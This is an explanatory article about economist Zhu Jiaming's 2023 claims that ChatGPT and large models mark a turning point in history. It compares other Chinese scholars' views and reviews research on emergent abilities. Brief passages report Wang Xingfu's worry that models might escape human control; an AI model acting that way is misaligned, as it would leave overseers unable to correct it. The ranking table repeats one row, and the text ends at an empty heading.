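# Zhu Jiaming's 2023 lectures and articles on ChatGPT as a turning point in human history

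## Zhu Jiaming's 2023 talks and articles, and who published them

Zhu Jiaming (朱嘉明) is a Chinese economist who said, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, that the technology behind it opened a new period of human civilisation. He discussed this at least four times in the first half of 2023: in the preface to a book, an interview with a state news agency, a talk at a technology summit in Guangzhou and an eighteen-page essay in a Hong Kong journal. In March he thought it was too early to speak of a threat to humanity, but by June he was asking whether people would eventually become the tools of the machines.

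### From market reform to digital money

Zhu made his name among the young economists who debated China's market reforms in the early 1980s. He, Wang Qishan (later China's vice-president), Weng Yongxi and Huang Jiangnan presented their views on the economy to Zhao Ziyang, premier for most of that decade, and the press came to call them the "Four Gentlemen". In 1984 Zhu worked at a research centre under the State Council, China's cabinet. That February he and three others proposed a national meeting of young and middle-aged economists, which took place in September at Moganshan, a hill resort in Zhejiang province. The organisers received more than 1,300 papers and chose participants based on their submissions, regardless of rank or degrees. Zhu oversaw the review of papers on industrial economics and led the discussion group on opening the coastal cities to the outside world.

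Historians of the reforms remember Moganshan mainly for its quarrel over prices, which helped bring about China's dual-track system, in which state-set and market prices existed side by side. Zhu was an organiser there, while Tian Yuan, Zhang Weiying, Hua Sheng and others put forward the rival positions on prices.

Zhu later worked for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and taught at the University of Vienna and at Taiwan University, according to the author's note in his Hong Kong essay, *人工智能大模型* (2023) ("Large models of artificial intelligence"). A fuller biography accompanies the March interview by China News Service reporters Xia Bin and Xie Longfei. The books it lists include *Non-Equilibrium Growth*, a history of two thousand years of Chinese money, a volume on blockchain (the shared ledger on which cryptocurrencies run) and digital currency, and another on the metaverse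 (the idea of a shared virtual world). He also advised the city government of Zhuhai and held a guest professorship at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen.

In 2023 his main post was chair of the academic and technical committee at a digital finance institute in Hengqin, the part of Zhuhai that faces Macau. The Hong Kong journal listed him with the same title at a "Digital Asset Research Institute", which may be the same institute or a related one. He still held the Hengqin post in December 2026, when Zhang Rui (2026) reported on one of his speeches in *经济学家朱嘉明：过剩资本是智能经济的根本推动力* ("Surplus capital is the fundamental driver of the intelligent economy"). So Zhu came to artificial intelligence from economic history and digital money. He is not a computer scientist and relies on other people's accounts for the technical parts of his argument.

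### ChatGPT, large models and AIGC

ChatGPT is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language and uses what the user wrote earlier in the conversation. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 as a standalone web page with a single input box. It had a million users after five days and 100 million after two months. GeekPark's *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), a fourth-anniversary article from a Chinese technology outlet, puts the number of weekly users in autumn 2026 at 1.2 billion.

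The program runs on what Chinese writers call a large model (大模型), a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers. Adjustable values called parameters determine the output for a given input, and training sets these values. During training, the computer takes a stretch of text from a book, a news article or Wikipedia, predicts the next word, compares the prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can produce grammatical and mostly sensible text, although nobody has written a rule of grammar into it.

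Engineers call this stage pre-training, which is the P in GPT, OpenAI's family of models. The G stands for "generative" and the T for "Transformer", a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A Transformer calculates how relevant each word in a passage is to every other. For ChatGPT, OpenAI then added reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's answers, a second model is trained to predict their scores, and the first is adjusted toward answers that the second rates highly.

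Zhu sets the threshold for a large model at 100 million parameters and adds that the standard keeps rising. The threshold is low enough that the first GPT, from 2018, met it with 117 million. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion a year later, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Researchers cared about this growth because some abilities seemed to appear abruptly as models got larger. Zhang Xiangyu, who led basic research at the Chinese AI company Megvii, told the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* (文汇报) in February 2023 that models had suddenly shown reasoning abilities once parameters and training data reached the scale of hundreds of billions. This is usually called emergence, and Zhu would give it considerable emphasis in June.

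The other common term was AIGC, short for "AI-generated content". It covers text, pictures, sound, video and computer code, and Chinese writers in 2023 used it for both the techniques and their output. English speakers mostly said "generative AI". ChatGPT was one of several AIGC products, which is why Zhu could write a preface to a book about AIGC and have reporters ask him about ChatGPT.

### A chatbot without a Chinese launch

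Chinese readers heard a great deal about ChatGPT before most of them could try it. In *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’*, Gordon (2023) wrote from Hong Kong in mid-January that he could not test the program because OpenAI did not offer it there or in mainland China. Some people found ways to use it anyway. Zhang Xiangyu said he used ChatGPT every day, and online groups formed to trade tips on earning money with it. Still, a large share of the public must have first learned of the chatbot from articles explaining it, which gave commentators unusual freedom in how they interpreted it.

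Experts were already discussing the wider questions when Zhu joined in. On 9 January the research arm of Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, held a forum whose guests included the computer scientist Yao Xin and the philosopher of technology Duan Weiwen. Pekingnology's *The Future of AIGC & ChatGPT* records that one of the questions put to them was how AI-generated content (AIGC) would affect the economy and society.

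When *Wenhui Daily* gave the subject a full page on 26 February, no Chinese competitor had reached the market. Alibaba was testing a chatbot on its own staff, and Tencent spoke only of research in progress. Baidu, the search company, had gone furthest. Its chief executive, Robin Li, promised investors that a product called Ernie Bot would open to the public in March. His remarks appear in Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*.

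*Wenhui Daily* described Chinese opinion as split between two camps. One thought a technological revolution was near and that it far exceeded Chinese capabilities. The other thought ChatGPT was overrated and that Chinese firms already had the underlying techniques. Zhang Cheng, an information management scholar at Fudan University, offered the best evidence for the second view. He pointed out that in March 2022 OpenAI had published a paper on InstructGPT, a system whose technical diagram was almost the same as ChatGPT's. He thought ChatGPT was new mostly in its product design, since people forgive inaccuracy in a chat and ChatGPT was very good at understanding requests and organizing answers. Both camps were arguing about technology and national standing, while Zhu made a much larger claim by comparing ChatGPT to the great breaks in human history.

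### Four appearances in six months

The first of these works was Zhu's preface to *AIGC: 智能创作时代* ("AIGC: The Age of Intelligent Creation"), a book that had recently come out when reporters spoke to him in March. The preface's best-known phrase compares the present change to the Neolithic, when people took up farming. The phrase reached a wider public because Xia and Xie quoted it in the introduction to their interview.

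That interview belongs to a China News Service series called "东西问" ("Questions East and West") and was in circulation by 15 March. It consists of questions and answers that the reporters say they excerpted from a longer conversation. The first four of the seven questions concern ChatGPT: whether it threatens people, whether it matters as much as Bill Gates had claimed, what risks it brings and whose jobs it might take. The last three concern China: how far the country lags, why it is better at applying technology than inventing it, and which lessons of the reform era could help. Zhu, a veteran of those reforms, answered the last question by recalling the national science conference of March 1978 and calling for a new "spring of science".

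On 25 May Zhu spoke at the AIGC summit of the Canton Tower Science and Technology Conference in Guangzhou. *Influence of AI technology on finance industry to be examined* (Nina and Jasmine, 2023) is a short English-language news item about the talk for GDToday, a Guangdong outlet whose reporters sign with first names only. It quotes a few sentences, including a forecast that AI would enter industrial practice within three years. Much of the rest concerns Hengqin, its tax concessions for metaverse companies and the work of Zhu's institute, which was then exploring a product that would combine digital humans (computer-generated characters) with 3D printing. Zhu admitted that the institute's research on financial services had not yet produced a mature result. Such a short item is weak evidence of what he said in the talk, and he may have said far more about history than the reporters included.

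The June essay is the fullest of the four and the only one in an academic journal. It appeared in issue 197 of *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀), a bimonthly from the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Its title describes large models as a landmark event of contemporary history. The essay has seven parts and a conclusion, with six diagrams and 36 notes. The first five parts mostly explain the technology, and most of the claims about knowledge, danger and human civilisation come after them. By June, Zhu could name two Chinese large models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and Huawei's Pangu.

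His notes show how he kept up with a fast-moving subject. They cite classic papers by Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton alongside posts from WeChat accounts, which account for four of the 36 notes. In one slip, Zhu or an editor spelled out "MaaS", the label of a layer in a diagram of the industry, as "Mobility as a Service" and translated it as a transport term. In this setting it means "model as a service". The error doesn't affect his historical argument, but it suggests that no specialist in machine learning read the technical sections closely before they went to print.

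Zhu's talk at the Guangzhou summit is the only one from 2023 with a firm date and a published report. He very probably gave others that year, given his post and the demand for speakers on the subject.

### Headlines, reposts and readers

Each outlet emphasised what suited its own readers. China News Service presented Zhu as a calming voice. Xia and Xie open by asking whether ChatGPT is friend or foe, and answer with his view that people and AI are in a friendly competition. A line above the interview assures readers that such applications pose no substantial threat to the job market as a whole. His comparison with the Neolithic, a far bigger claim, gets one sentence. GDToday put finance in its headline and left civilisation out of its report. Only the Hong Kong journal, which had the most specialised readership, put the historical claim in the title of its article.

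Wenxuecity, a Chinese-language website with a mainly overseas readership, reposted the interview together with the biography. No attendance figures, view counts or reader comments have come to light for any of the four talks and articles, nor has any count of citations to the essay. The available evidence doesn't show whether they circulated widely, since many newspapers can run a news agency's copy without leaving a trace.

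None of Zhu's known 2023 lectures has the phrase "turning point in human history" in its title. The phrase appears in the China Europe International Business School's *中欧合聚特辑:人工智能与未来世界* (2023) ("Artificial intelligence and the future world"), which announced a lecture by Chen Fangzheng, a physicist and historian of science. The announcement describes GPT as more than a technical advance and as the symbol of such a turning point. Chen spoke at the school's Beijing campus on 23 May, two days before Zhu's appearance in Guangzhou. Chen also founded *Twenty-First Century* in 1990, so the two men are easy to confuse. In these months Zhu called ChatGPT and large models a "milestone", a "landmark event" and, in the June essay, a "watershed".

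The press still covers Zhu, though now largely in the business pages. In September 2026 *National Business Daily* (每日经济新闻) published a conversation with him under a headline that called AI "a new economic species" and urged investors to wake up. A nearly identical headline three days later used softer wording, urging them to update their way of thinking. The paper also organised the conference in Hefei where he spoke that December, and it covered the speech twice in one afternoon. The first report, Zhang Rui's *经济学家朱嘉明：2026年人工智能进入AGI时代* (2026), led with Zhu's statement that AI had that year entered the age of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The second, longer report led with capital and investment.

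## Early 2023: the comparison with the Neolithic age and the case against alarm

Zhu made his largest claim of early 2023 in the preface to the AIGC book, where he called the "intelligent digital transformation" then under way a paradigm shift in civilisation comparable to the Neolithic age. Xia and Xie quoted the phrase without the reasoning behind it, but their interview gives a fair idea of what he expected to change. In the interview he ranked ChatGPT itself much lower, calling it a milestone in the development of AIGC. He reserved the Neolithic comparison for the whole shift to digital and intelligent technology.

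### Farming and artificial intelligence

The Neolithic is the last part of the Stone Age, when hunter-gatherers began to grow crops and keep animals. This started in southwest Asia roughly 12,000 years ago, and people in China domesticated rice and millet independently. Farmers had to stay near their fields, so permanent villages became common. A good harvest also left more grain than the growers could eat. The surplus fed potters, priests and soldiers, and gave rulers something to tax. In the 1930s the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe named the change the "Neolithic Revolution", by analogy with the Industrial Revolution.

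Zhu's account of the present change is mostly economic. He told Xia and Xie that ChatGPT was already more than an AI product, because it joined artificial intelligence to economic activity and everyday life. He thought this altered the traditional principles of economics, though he didn't say which ones. He expected AI products to become a large share of the active participants on the internet, and people to hand their simpler creative work to AI and their physical work to robots. He described this as a migration from the generation before artificial intelligence to the one after it.

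The comparison works best for labour. Farming changed most people's daily work, and Zhu expected something similar from robots and programs that can write. Cheaper knowledge also loosely resembles the grain surplus, though Zhu doesn't draw this parallel. ShanghaiTech University's *通用智能相变后的宏观格局与机遇* (2026) ("The landscape and opportunities after the phase change in general intelligence") explains each leap in computing by a collapse in the cost of one input. The web made information much cheaper from 1995, and ChatGPT did the same for knowledge from November 2022. Before then, each additional piece of expert knowledge took someone years of education and hours of work. A company that has paid to train a large model can supply the next answer for very little.

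Zhu's comparison with the Neolithic is weakest on timescale. Plants and animals took many generations to domesticate, and archaeologists rank the Neolithic so high because they can see the cities and states that followed. Zhu was writing within months of ChatGPT's release, so his comparison is a forecast, although he phrased it as a description. Nothing that happened by 2026 could settle it.

Zhang Lijian, a doctoral candidate in sociology in Singapore, raises a different objection in *多元開放的全球人工智能治理* (2025) ("Plural and open global governance of AI"), which appeared in the same Hong Kong journal as Zhu's June essay. Zhang does not mention Zhu, but draws on *The Dawn of Everything*, in which the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow accept that technology has shaped societies but deny that it drives social evolution by itself. People choose which techniques they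 want, and Zhang adds that they could one day discard machines that threaten them. Farming is one of the book's main examples. Graeber and Wengrow describe communities that grew crops for long periods without depending on them, and others that gave up cultivation.

This objection undermines any version of the comparison in which a new technique automatically produces a new civilisation. Zhu sometimes talked that way, saying several times in one interview that AI "forces" people to develop. But he also wanted law and regulation to keep pace with technology, which makes no sense if society can't influence the outcome. The objection doesn't affect a comparison of size alone, because farming eventually transformed human life almost everywhere, no matter how many communities hesitated to adopt it.

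In Zhang's example of public choice, Germans changed the terms on which they accepted a technology, which is more modest than discarding it. They objected when Google photographed their faces and houses for its maps. After lawsuits, Google improved its privacy policy, and the public slowly came to accept the service. The company updated its German street pictures in 2022.

### "Friendly competition"

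In the interview, Zhu also largely agreed with a more modest comparison, Bill Gates's claim that ChatGPT would matter as much as the personal computer and the internet. He saw AIGC as the next major revolution after those two, one that took the internet into a new stage. Few historians would rank the personal computer with the invention of farming, so both comparisons can be true only if Gates's is about one product and the preface's is about everything that may grow out of it. Zhu did not make this distinction explicit, and a reader who saw only the interview's introduction could easily have thought he meant a chatbot in both cases.

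Zhu was very calm in March, which is strange given how large he thought the change was. He described the relation between people and AI as a friendly competition that would not drive humans into a corner. He considered talk of a threat premature "for now" and thought the urgent job was to understand the new techniques and use them to remake existing industries. One man whom China Daily (2023) quoted in April also thought it too early to worry about the risks, because Chinese companies were still about two years behind GPT-4. He reasoned that the dangers would become a Chinese problem only once China had a powerful model of its own.

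Zhu's own reasons were broader. Some people feared that chatbots would weaken human thinking, but he expected them to strengthen it. He argued that once people find that AI can do whatever they can do, they must ask what is left for them, and that asking is itself progress. This is the weakest part of his case, because a person who faces that question may give up instead. In *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* (2023) ("The arrival of post-Anthropocene civilisation and the ultimate question of ChatGPT"), Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan University, wrote that GPT might make students learn more efficiently, or might make them so dependent on it that they lost the motivation to learn.

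When the reporters raised academic fraud, misuse and the safety of public opinion, Zhu offered two remedies. He said governments should build a regulatory system and update the law as the technology changes. He left the rest to technical progress, since some of today's problems would disappear at the next stage. A model that makes fewer mistakes does need less checking, but a better model also writes better student essays, which makes that kind of fraud harder to catch. Zhang Lijian rejects relying on progress outright. He argues that when AI has consequences a society can't sustain, people should rule them out by social choice and stop insisting that technical problems have technical solutions.

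Zhu expected no large-scale unemployment from AI for two or three years. Over the longer run, he expected people to move to more advanced creative work while robots relieved them of physical labour. He said that humanity would need more entrepreneurs to open new fields and industries, but he did not estimate how many jobs they would create or how quickly.

Much of Zhu's optimism concerned China. He admitted that the country was well behind and that OpenAI led almost alone. He thought following at a steady speed would not be enough, so he proposed working backwards, using AIGC heavily to create demand for the industries that support it. He compared this to the ancient story of Tian Ji, who won a series of horse races by choosing which of his horses to run against each of his opponent's. He saw China's strengths as its large market, complete range of industries and engineers, and its weakness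 as a shortage of people in basic research. He wanted investors to wait three to five years or longer for returns, because a company that ran out of money might change course just as it was about to succeed. He also wanted a shorter education for top scientists, comparing their most explosive years to an athlete's.

His call for a new "spring of science" is part of this programme. The phrase comes from the title of the scholar Guo Moruo's written speech for the 1978 science conference, whose central theme was Deng Xiaoping's idea that science and technology are productive forces. Zhu argued that China's reforms had really begun there, as a reform of science, and that the main lesson of the period was to free people's thinking. Given his history, he saw a powerful new technology primarily as an opportunity that China might miss.

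### The forecasts three years later

Zhu's forecasts from March ran out between March 2025 and March 2026, and the one from Guangzhou in May 2026.

Zhu's cautious claim about jobs was right. In April 2026, Li Jia, dean of economics at Singapore Management University, wrote in *AI时代如何应对就业冲击* ("How to respond to the employment shock in the AI era") (2026) that AI would reshape employment but that the real, large-scale shock had not yet fully arrived. Two months earlier, he had warned that short-term shocks could build into a systemic risk if policy reacted too late. In late November, Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, still spoke of mass unemployment as something AI might bring, according to 第一财经's *前世行首席经济学家：AI时代，如何避免失业与财富集中？* (2026).

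Zhu's other statement on jobs, that applications like ChatGPT would pose no substantial threat to the job market as a whole, had no time limit and looks much less safe. The economist Simon Johnson told the *South China Morning Post* that it was too early to be sure, but that AI would probably replace many people who do fairly routine work. In Wong (2026), *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China's 'over-automation' problem*, he singles out early-career white-collar workers, along with information processing and compliance. In May 2026, Li Jia raised the central question of whether ordinary employment policy could cope if AI replaced workers faster than the economy created new jobs and moved people into them. Zhu's argument depends on entrepreneurs keeping pace with those losses, and he had offered no reason to think they would.

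Zhu also forecast that AIGC would gradually enter its *gaochao* (高潮), which can mean a high tide or a climax, within two or three years. ChatGPT's user numbers alone show that he was right if he meant a high tide. But AI was still growing too fast in 2026 for that year to be a climax. In the December speech that Zhang Rui reported, Zhu put AI's share of the world's venture capital at 18 per cent in 2023 and 71 per cent in the first three quarters of 2026. He also said that the length of task a leading model could finish alone had grown from a few hours to about 40 hours in little more than a year.

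A textbook from Shanghai Jiao Tong University is one example of how ordinary AI-generated content had become. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the American company Anthropic, wrote the fourteen chapters of *Hello, AI* (2026) and drew the diagrams on 2 September, the day of its public release. Another program made the illustrations from Claude's instructions. A computer science professor reviewed the book and teaches the course, which is open to the whole university.

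In Guangzhou, Zhu predicted that within three years a "fourth wave" of AI would arrive, in which industry would put AI into practice and it would change everyone's way of life. Nina and Jasmine don't list the three earlier waves, so only his description of the fourth can be tested. As evidence, he cited the speed of recent products, saying that large language models had brought AGI closer and that Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, had gained over a million users in about 20 days. The news item credits Worldcoin to OpenAI, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded it as a separate venture.

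Industrial practice changed more slowly than user numbers suggest. In *AI的应用步伐与工作的未来* ("The pace of AI adoption and the future of work"), published in June 2026, the labour economist Christopher Pissarides explained that firms were hesitating because they lacked infrastructure and usable data, and faced serious uncertainty about both the technology and its regulation. In *AI对经济意味着什么* ("What AI means for the economy"), the Peking University economist Huang Yiping (2026) recalled the "Solow paradox", in which computers spread through almost every workplace, yet for years economists could hardly find them in the productivity figures, although the gains did come later. He expected AI to follow a similarly complicated path. So Zhu was right that industry would start to use AI by 2026, but he promised too much in saying that "everyone's" way of life would change within three years.

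China's position is harder to assess because people disagreed about the starting point. In the month that *China Daily* printed the two-year estimate, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, placed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence among the three organisations at the very front, beside Google and the partnership of OpenAI and Microsoft. Zhao Yue's *Microsoft president says China's companies will become close rival of ChatGPT* reports his remarks. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor and had little obvious reason to flatter a rival, but most Chinese commentators, including Zhu, saw a much wider gap.

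The gap did narrow, though hardly by the route Zhu had recommended. He had hoped that pressure from applications would advance the models, but the models came first and the applications followed. Wang Xingfu's *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* (2025) ("Technical breakthroughs and reflections on risk in the AI era") describes how the Hangzhou company DeepSeek startled American competitors and investors with two models that were powerful, cheap and free to download. Chinese websites, cloud platforms and government systems then adopted them, as did users in medicine, education and business.

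In 2026, the large Chinese company Tencent was still on the defensive in applications, too. That June, its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, answered complaints about its slowness by calling AI a long-term game. He said in Yicai's *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism* that ChatGPT and Claude, both American, would not remain the only two "super-apps".

### From no revolution to a post-human civilisation

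Other Chinese scholars and officials also assessed ChatGPT's historical importance in the same months, and none of those discussed here named Zhu. Their assessments differ partly because they measured different things. About a year after ChatGPT's release, Li Zheng, in *人工智能的竞争将围绕三个层面展开* ("Competition in AI will unfold on three levels"), found that the worldwide discussion had still not produced a dominant view.

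Wu Jun, a former senior researcher at Google and former vice-president of Tencent, gave ChatGPT the lowest ranking. In a livestream on 3 April he said that it was no new revolution and compared the excitement to earlier crazes for blockchain and the metaverse. 21CTO's *Why ChatGPT Isn't a New Revolution* gives the date, but the fullest account of his reasons is a summary by dbaplus Community, an association of database professionals, so his exact wording is uncertain. He traced language models to 1972, when Fred Jelinek's team at IBM began to estimate the probability of word sequences in order to recognise speech. Models of the 1990s had about six million parameters, and ChatGPT had some 200 billion. Wu thought the principle had stayed the same while computing power, data and training methods had improved. He expected ChatGPT to take over formulaic writing such as routine reports, to have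 little effect on original research, and to make money mainly for companies that sell computing power.

Wu was right that ChatGPT rests on an old principle, but an old principle can have new effects when engineers apply it at thirty thousand times the scale. His claim that AI could not do original research has not held up. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checked code. Zhu cited it in his December speech as evidence that AI had begun to solve unknown problems in basic science.

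Wen Yi, an economist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who also writes on the history of science, ranked ChatGPT one step higher, calling it a milestone of the third industrial revolution but denying that it opened a fourth. In Antai College of Economics and Management's *Wen Yi* (2023), he classifies industrial revolutions by what machines do more than by the energy that drives them. In the first, machines replaced manual labour and mass-produced consumer goods such as textiles. In the second, machines made machines, along with the steel and other materials that industry needed. The third is the information revolution, in which machines replace brainwork, as ChatGPT does.

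Wen adds a theory of growth that he compares to the development of an embryo. In this theory, each revolution takes a long time and creates the markets and money that the next one needs. Britain's textile mills, for example, created the demand for machines, fuel, transport and steel that led to heavy industry. Wen's scheme is a useful check on loose claims, and it is consistent with Zhu's agreement with Gates, since the personal computer and the internet also belong to the information revolution. But it is little help in judging how large a change is, because even a machine that did all the world's mental work would still fall within Wen's third revolution.

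Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, did speak of a new industrial revolution. He told a Beijing conference on 9 June that ChatGPT was bringing general artificial intelligence closer and changing the social relations of production, a Marxist term for how people organise work and ownership. According to the translation in CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* (2023), he gave three economic reasons. People and machines would divide intellectual work between them, new kinds of business would displace existing ones in search and advertising, and countries with computing power, algorithms and data would gain an advantage in the world economy. Wen could accept all three effects and still refuse the label, because he based it on kinds of labour rather than on consequences like these. Tencent's chief executive,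 Pony Ma, had made a similar comparison in May. He first saw AI as a once-in-a-decade opportunity, then decided that it came once in several hundred years, like the Industrial Revolution, as Li (2023) reported in *Pony Ma*.

Chen Fangzheng used "turning point in human history" to mean more than a change in industry. The main reason given in the announcement of his lecture is that GPT's success at answering questions, writing programs and even taking professional examinations already showed something like human intelligence. In his outline, Chen asked whether people could control AI and ended with its relation to the evolution of life. He seems to have had a longer scale in mind than economic history, but the outline only lists topics and doesn't argue for this view.

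Wang Xingfu provided the argument. He began with the same sequence that lies behind Zhu's preface, from gathering to farming, then to industrial and post-industrial society. Each change gave people new powers, reorganised their activities and redistributed the benefits and burdens, and Wang saw little difference with GPT in these respects. But he also made a distinction that would rank GPT above the Neolithic. He argued that earlier technology had changed people's surroundings, from global transport to the structure of cells and atoms, but had not changed human thought itself. Civilisation rested on the human brain and natural language, and the limits of the brain were also the limits of civilisation. GPT moved conversation in natural language onto a machine with far more memory and computing power, which Wang saw as the start of a "post-human" civilisation.

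Much here depends on whether a machine that uses language well is also thinking. Wang said that GPT had a humanlike consciousness "in the sense of appearances", and that arguing over its inner life would become pointless once it could do what people could not. That is a reasonable way to judge its effects on society, but it doesn't settle whether GPT is conscious. His conclusion was far less reassuring than Zhu's in March. Wang argued that even the experts could not explain how GPT's abilities arose, so they could not guarantee that it would always obey, and he asked whether people had made something that could escape their control altogether. He wanted the people who would live with the technology to have a say in its design from the start.

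## June 2023: the argument that large models divide human history

Zhu made his own case in a long essay in June, writing that large models are a watershed in the history of artificial intelligence, and even in the history of human civilisation since the Industrial Revolution. He never lists his premises in one place, but his argument is roughly as follows. AI research advanced from machine learning to deep learning and then to generative large models. Once these models passed a critical size, they suddenly acquired new abilities that amount to a kind of thinking. Machines that think can produce knowledge, which only people had done before, so their appearance divides human history.

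Zhu gives a different reason in the watershed sentence. Before large models, he says, people mostly discussed how to adapt to machines and cooperate with robots, whereas now they must understand the models and foresee when AI will become dangerous. A change of topic is a weak reason to divide civilisation. The date is also doubtful, since Zhu cites Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote about machines replacing people decades earlier. Zhu's case therefore depends on the technical premises.

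### How large a turning point?

ChatGPT plays a small part in the essay. Zhu introduces it as an improvement on GPT-3 through training on human feedback, and he calls GPT-3, rather than ChatGPT, a milestone in the history of human technology. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT. Zhu adds that people are entering an age of large models more than an age of AI.

With the claims from earlier in the year, this makes six rankings, given here from the narrowest history to the longest:

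| Where | What Zhu ranked | What he measured it against |
|---|---|---|
| March interview | ChatGPT, as a milestone | The development of AIGC |
| March interview | ChatGPT and AIGC | The personal computer and the internet, about 50 years |
| June essay | Large models, as a watershed | The history of AI, 67 years from the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 |
| June essay | Large models, as a watershed | Civilisation since the Industrial Revolution, about 250 years |
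| Preface | The "intelligent digital transformation" | The Neolithic age, which began some 12,000 years ago |
| Preface | The "intelligent digital transformation" | The Neolithic age, which began some 12,000 years ago |

The claim that GPT-3 is a milestone is fairly modest, despite the long history behind it. A milestone is less significant than a watershed, because a long history can have many milestones.

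Taken literally, "ChatGPT is a turning point" describes only the two claims from the interview. If "ChatGPT" is shorthand for large models in general, it can also cover the two watersheds. Neither reading covers the preface, where Zhu ranked a wider change. The June claim is much easier to defend than the Neolithic one, because large models could matter more than electricity and the computer, and so divide the period since the Industrial Revolution, without changing human life as much as farming did.

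### From Turing to BERT

Zhu's history of AI has three milestones. The first is machine learning, in which a computer improves from data without explicit instructions. Zhu traces it to Alan Turing's 1950 paper and to a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that learned to play checkers. The second is deep learning, which uses networks with many layers of simple computing units between input and output. Zhu dates it to Geoffrey Hinton's work of 2006, and his classic example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The third is generative large models, for which Zhu's representative event is Google's release of the language model BERT in October 2018.

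BERT is an odd choice. It learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, and engineers used it mainly to classify passages or find answers in them, not to write. A larger difficulty is that each milestone contains the next, since deep learning is a branch of machine learning and large models are deep networks. Zhu himself says that today's models still work on the basic principle of the perceptron, a simple network that Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1958. This is close to Wu Jun's reason for denying that ChatGPT was a revolution.

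The systems did become more general. In his conclusion, Zhu adapts the investor Kai-Fu Lee's distinction between AI 1.0, which needed people to label data for each narrow field, and AI 2.0, which learns from masses of unlabelled data and works across fields. One model can translate, summarise and write code, which is a real break with earlier practice.

Zhu goes further and declares that the old boundaries between weak, strong and super AI no longer exist. Weak AI performs particular tasks, strong AI matches people at all tasks, and super AI surpasses them. Large models do blur the boundary between weak and strong AI, because they perform many tasks without matching people at all of them. Zhu still relies on such boundaries, however, when he writes elsewhere in the essay that a truly general model is a long way off, and when he announces in December 2026 that AI has entered the age of AGI.

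### Sudden abilities

The technical history is continuous, so Zhu relies on emergence to argue that large models mark a break. He writes that a model does no better than chance on a problem until it reaches a critical point, after which its performance improves explosively. He cites *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller ones.

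The abilities Wei and colleagues describe appear at different model sizes. GPT-3 began to add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters but needed 175 billion for four or five digits. In a test of word meanings in context, models did no better than chance until Google built one with 540 billion. Writing out intermediate steps began to help models with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, less than half of Zhu's minimum for a "large" model. Wei and colleagues also note that better data can lower the threshold for an ability. They warn that all-or-nothing marking might make steady progress look like a leap, though they think this can't be the whole explanation.

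In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned that warning into a theory. They assume that as a model grows, its chance p of getting one token right (a token is a word, part of a word or a digit) rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and earns a point only when all of them are right, the expected score is roughly p to the power L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.9 lifts the score from 3 per cent to 17 and then 59. The average number of wrong tokens, L × (1 − p), falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Giving points only for fully correct answers therefore makes steady improvement look like a leap.

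They tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth curves. When they used more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

Counting wrong tokens can also mislead, because it can make a badly wrong answer look nearly correct, as Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong, but it is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) still found some jumps when using continuous measures of how much probability a model gave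 to the right option.

Later experiments explain why both sides could find evidence. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add long numbers, repeating the training hundreds of times from different random starting points. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, those that had learned the skill and those that had not. The share that had learned it rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one model at each size because of the cost, so they will see a sudden leap when a run happens to land in the successful cluster.

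In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each. The ability to repeat an earlier sequence appeared abruptly and at unpredictable points in training, though on average sooner in larger models. It appeared when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version of the model from just before the ability appeared, that version could do most of the task.

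Three of the five sizes in that experiment fall below Zhu's threshold, so sudden learning isn't unique to large models. Berti and colleagues summarise a study by Sun and Wang that compared thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found gradual, uneven changes, with no sharp transition on any of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness of emergence as contested. Zhu was right that individual abilities can appear abruptly, but the evidence doesn't support a single critical point that divides large models from everything before them.

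Zhu's claim that large models divide human history could hold even if the models improve gradually. Steam engines improved by small steps for decades and still transformed industry. Whether large models mark a turning point depends on what they can eventually do, and Zhu himself expected their growth to meet physical limits and diminishing returns.

### Thinking, and a "high IQ"

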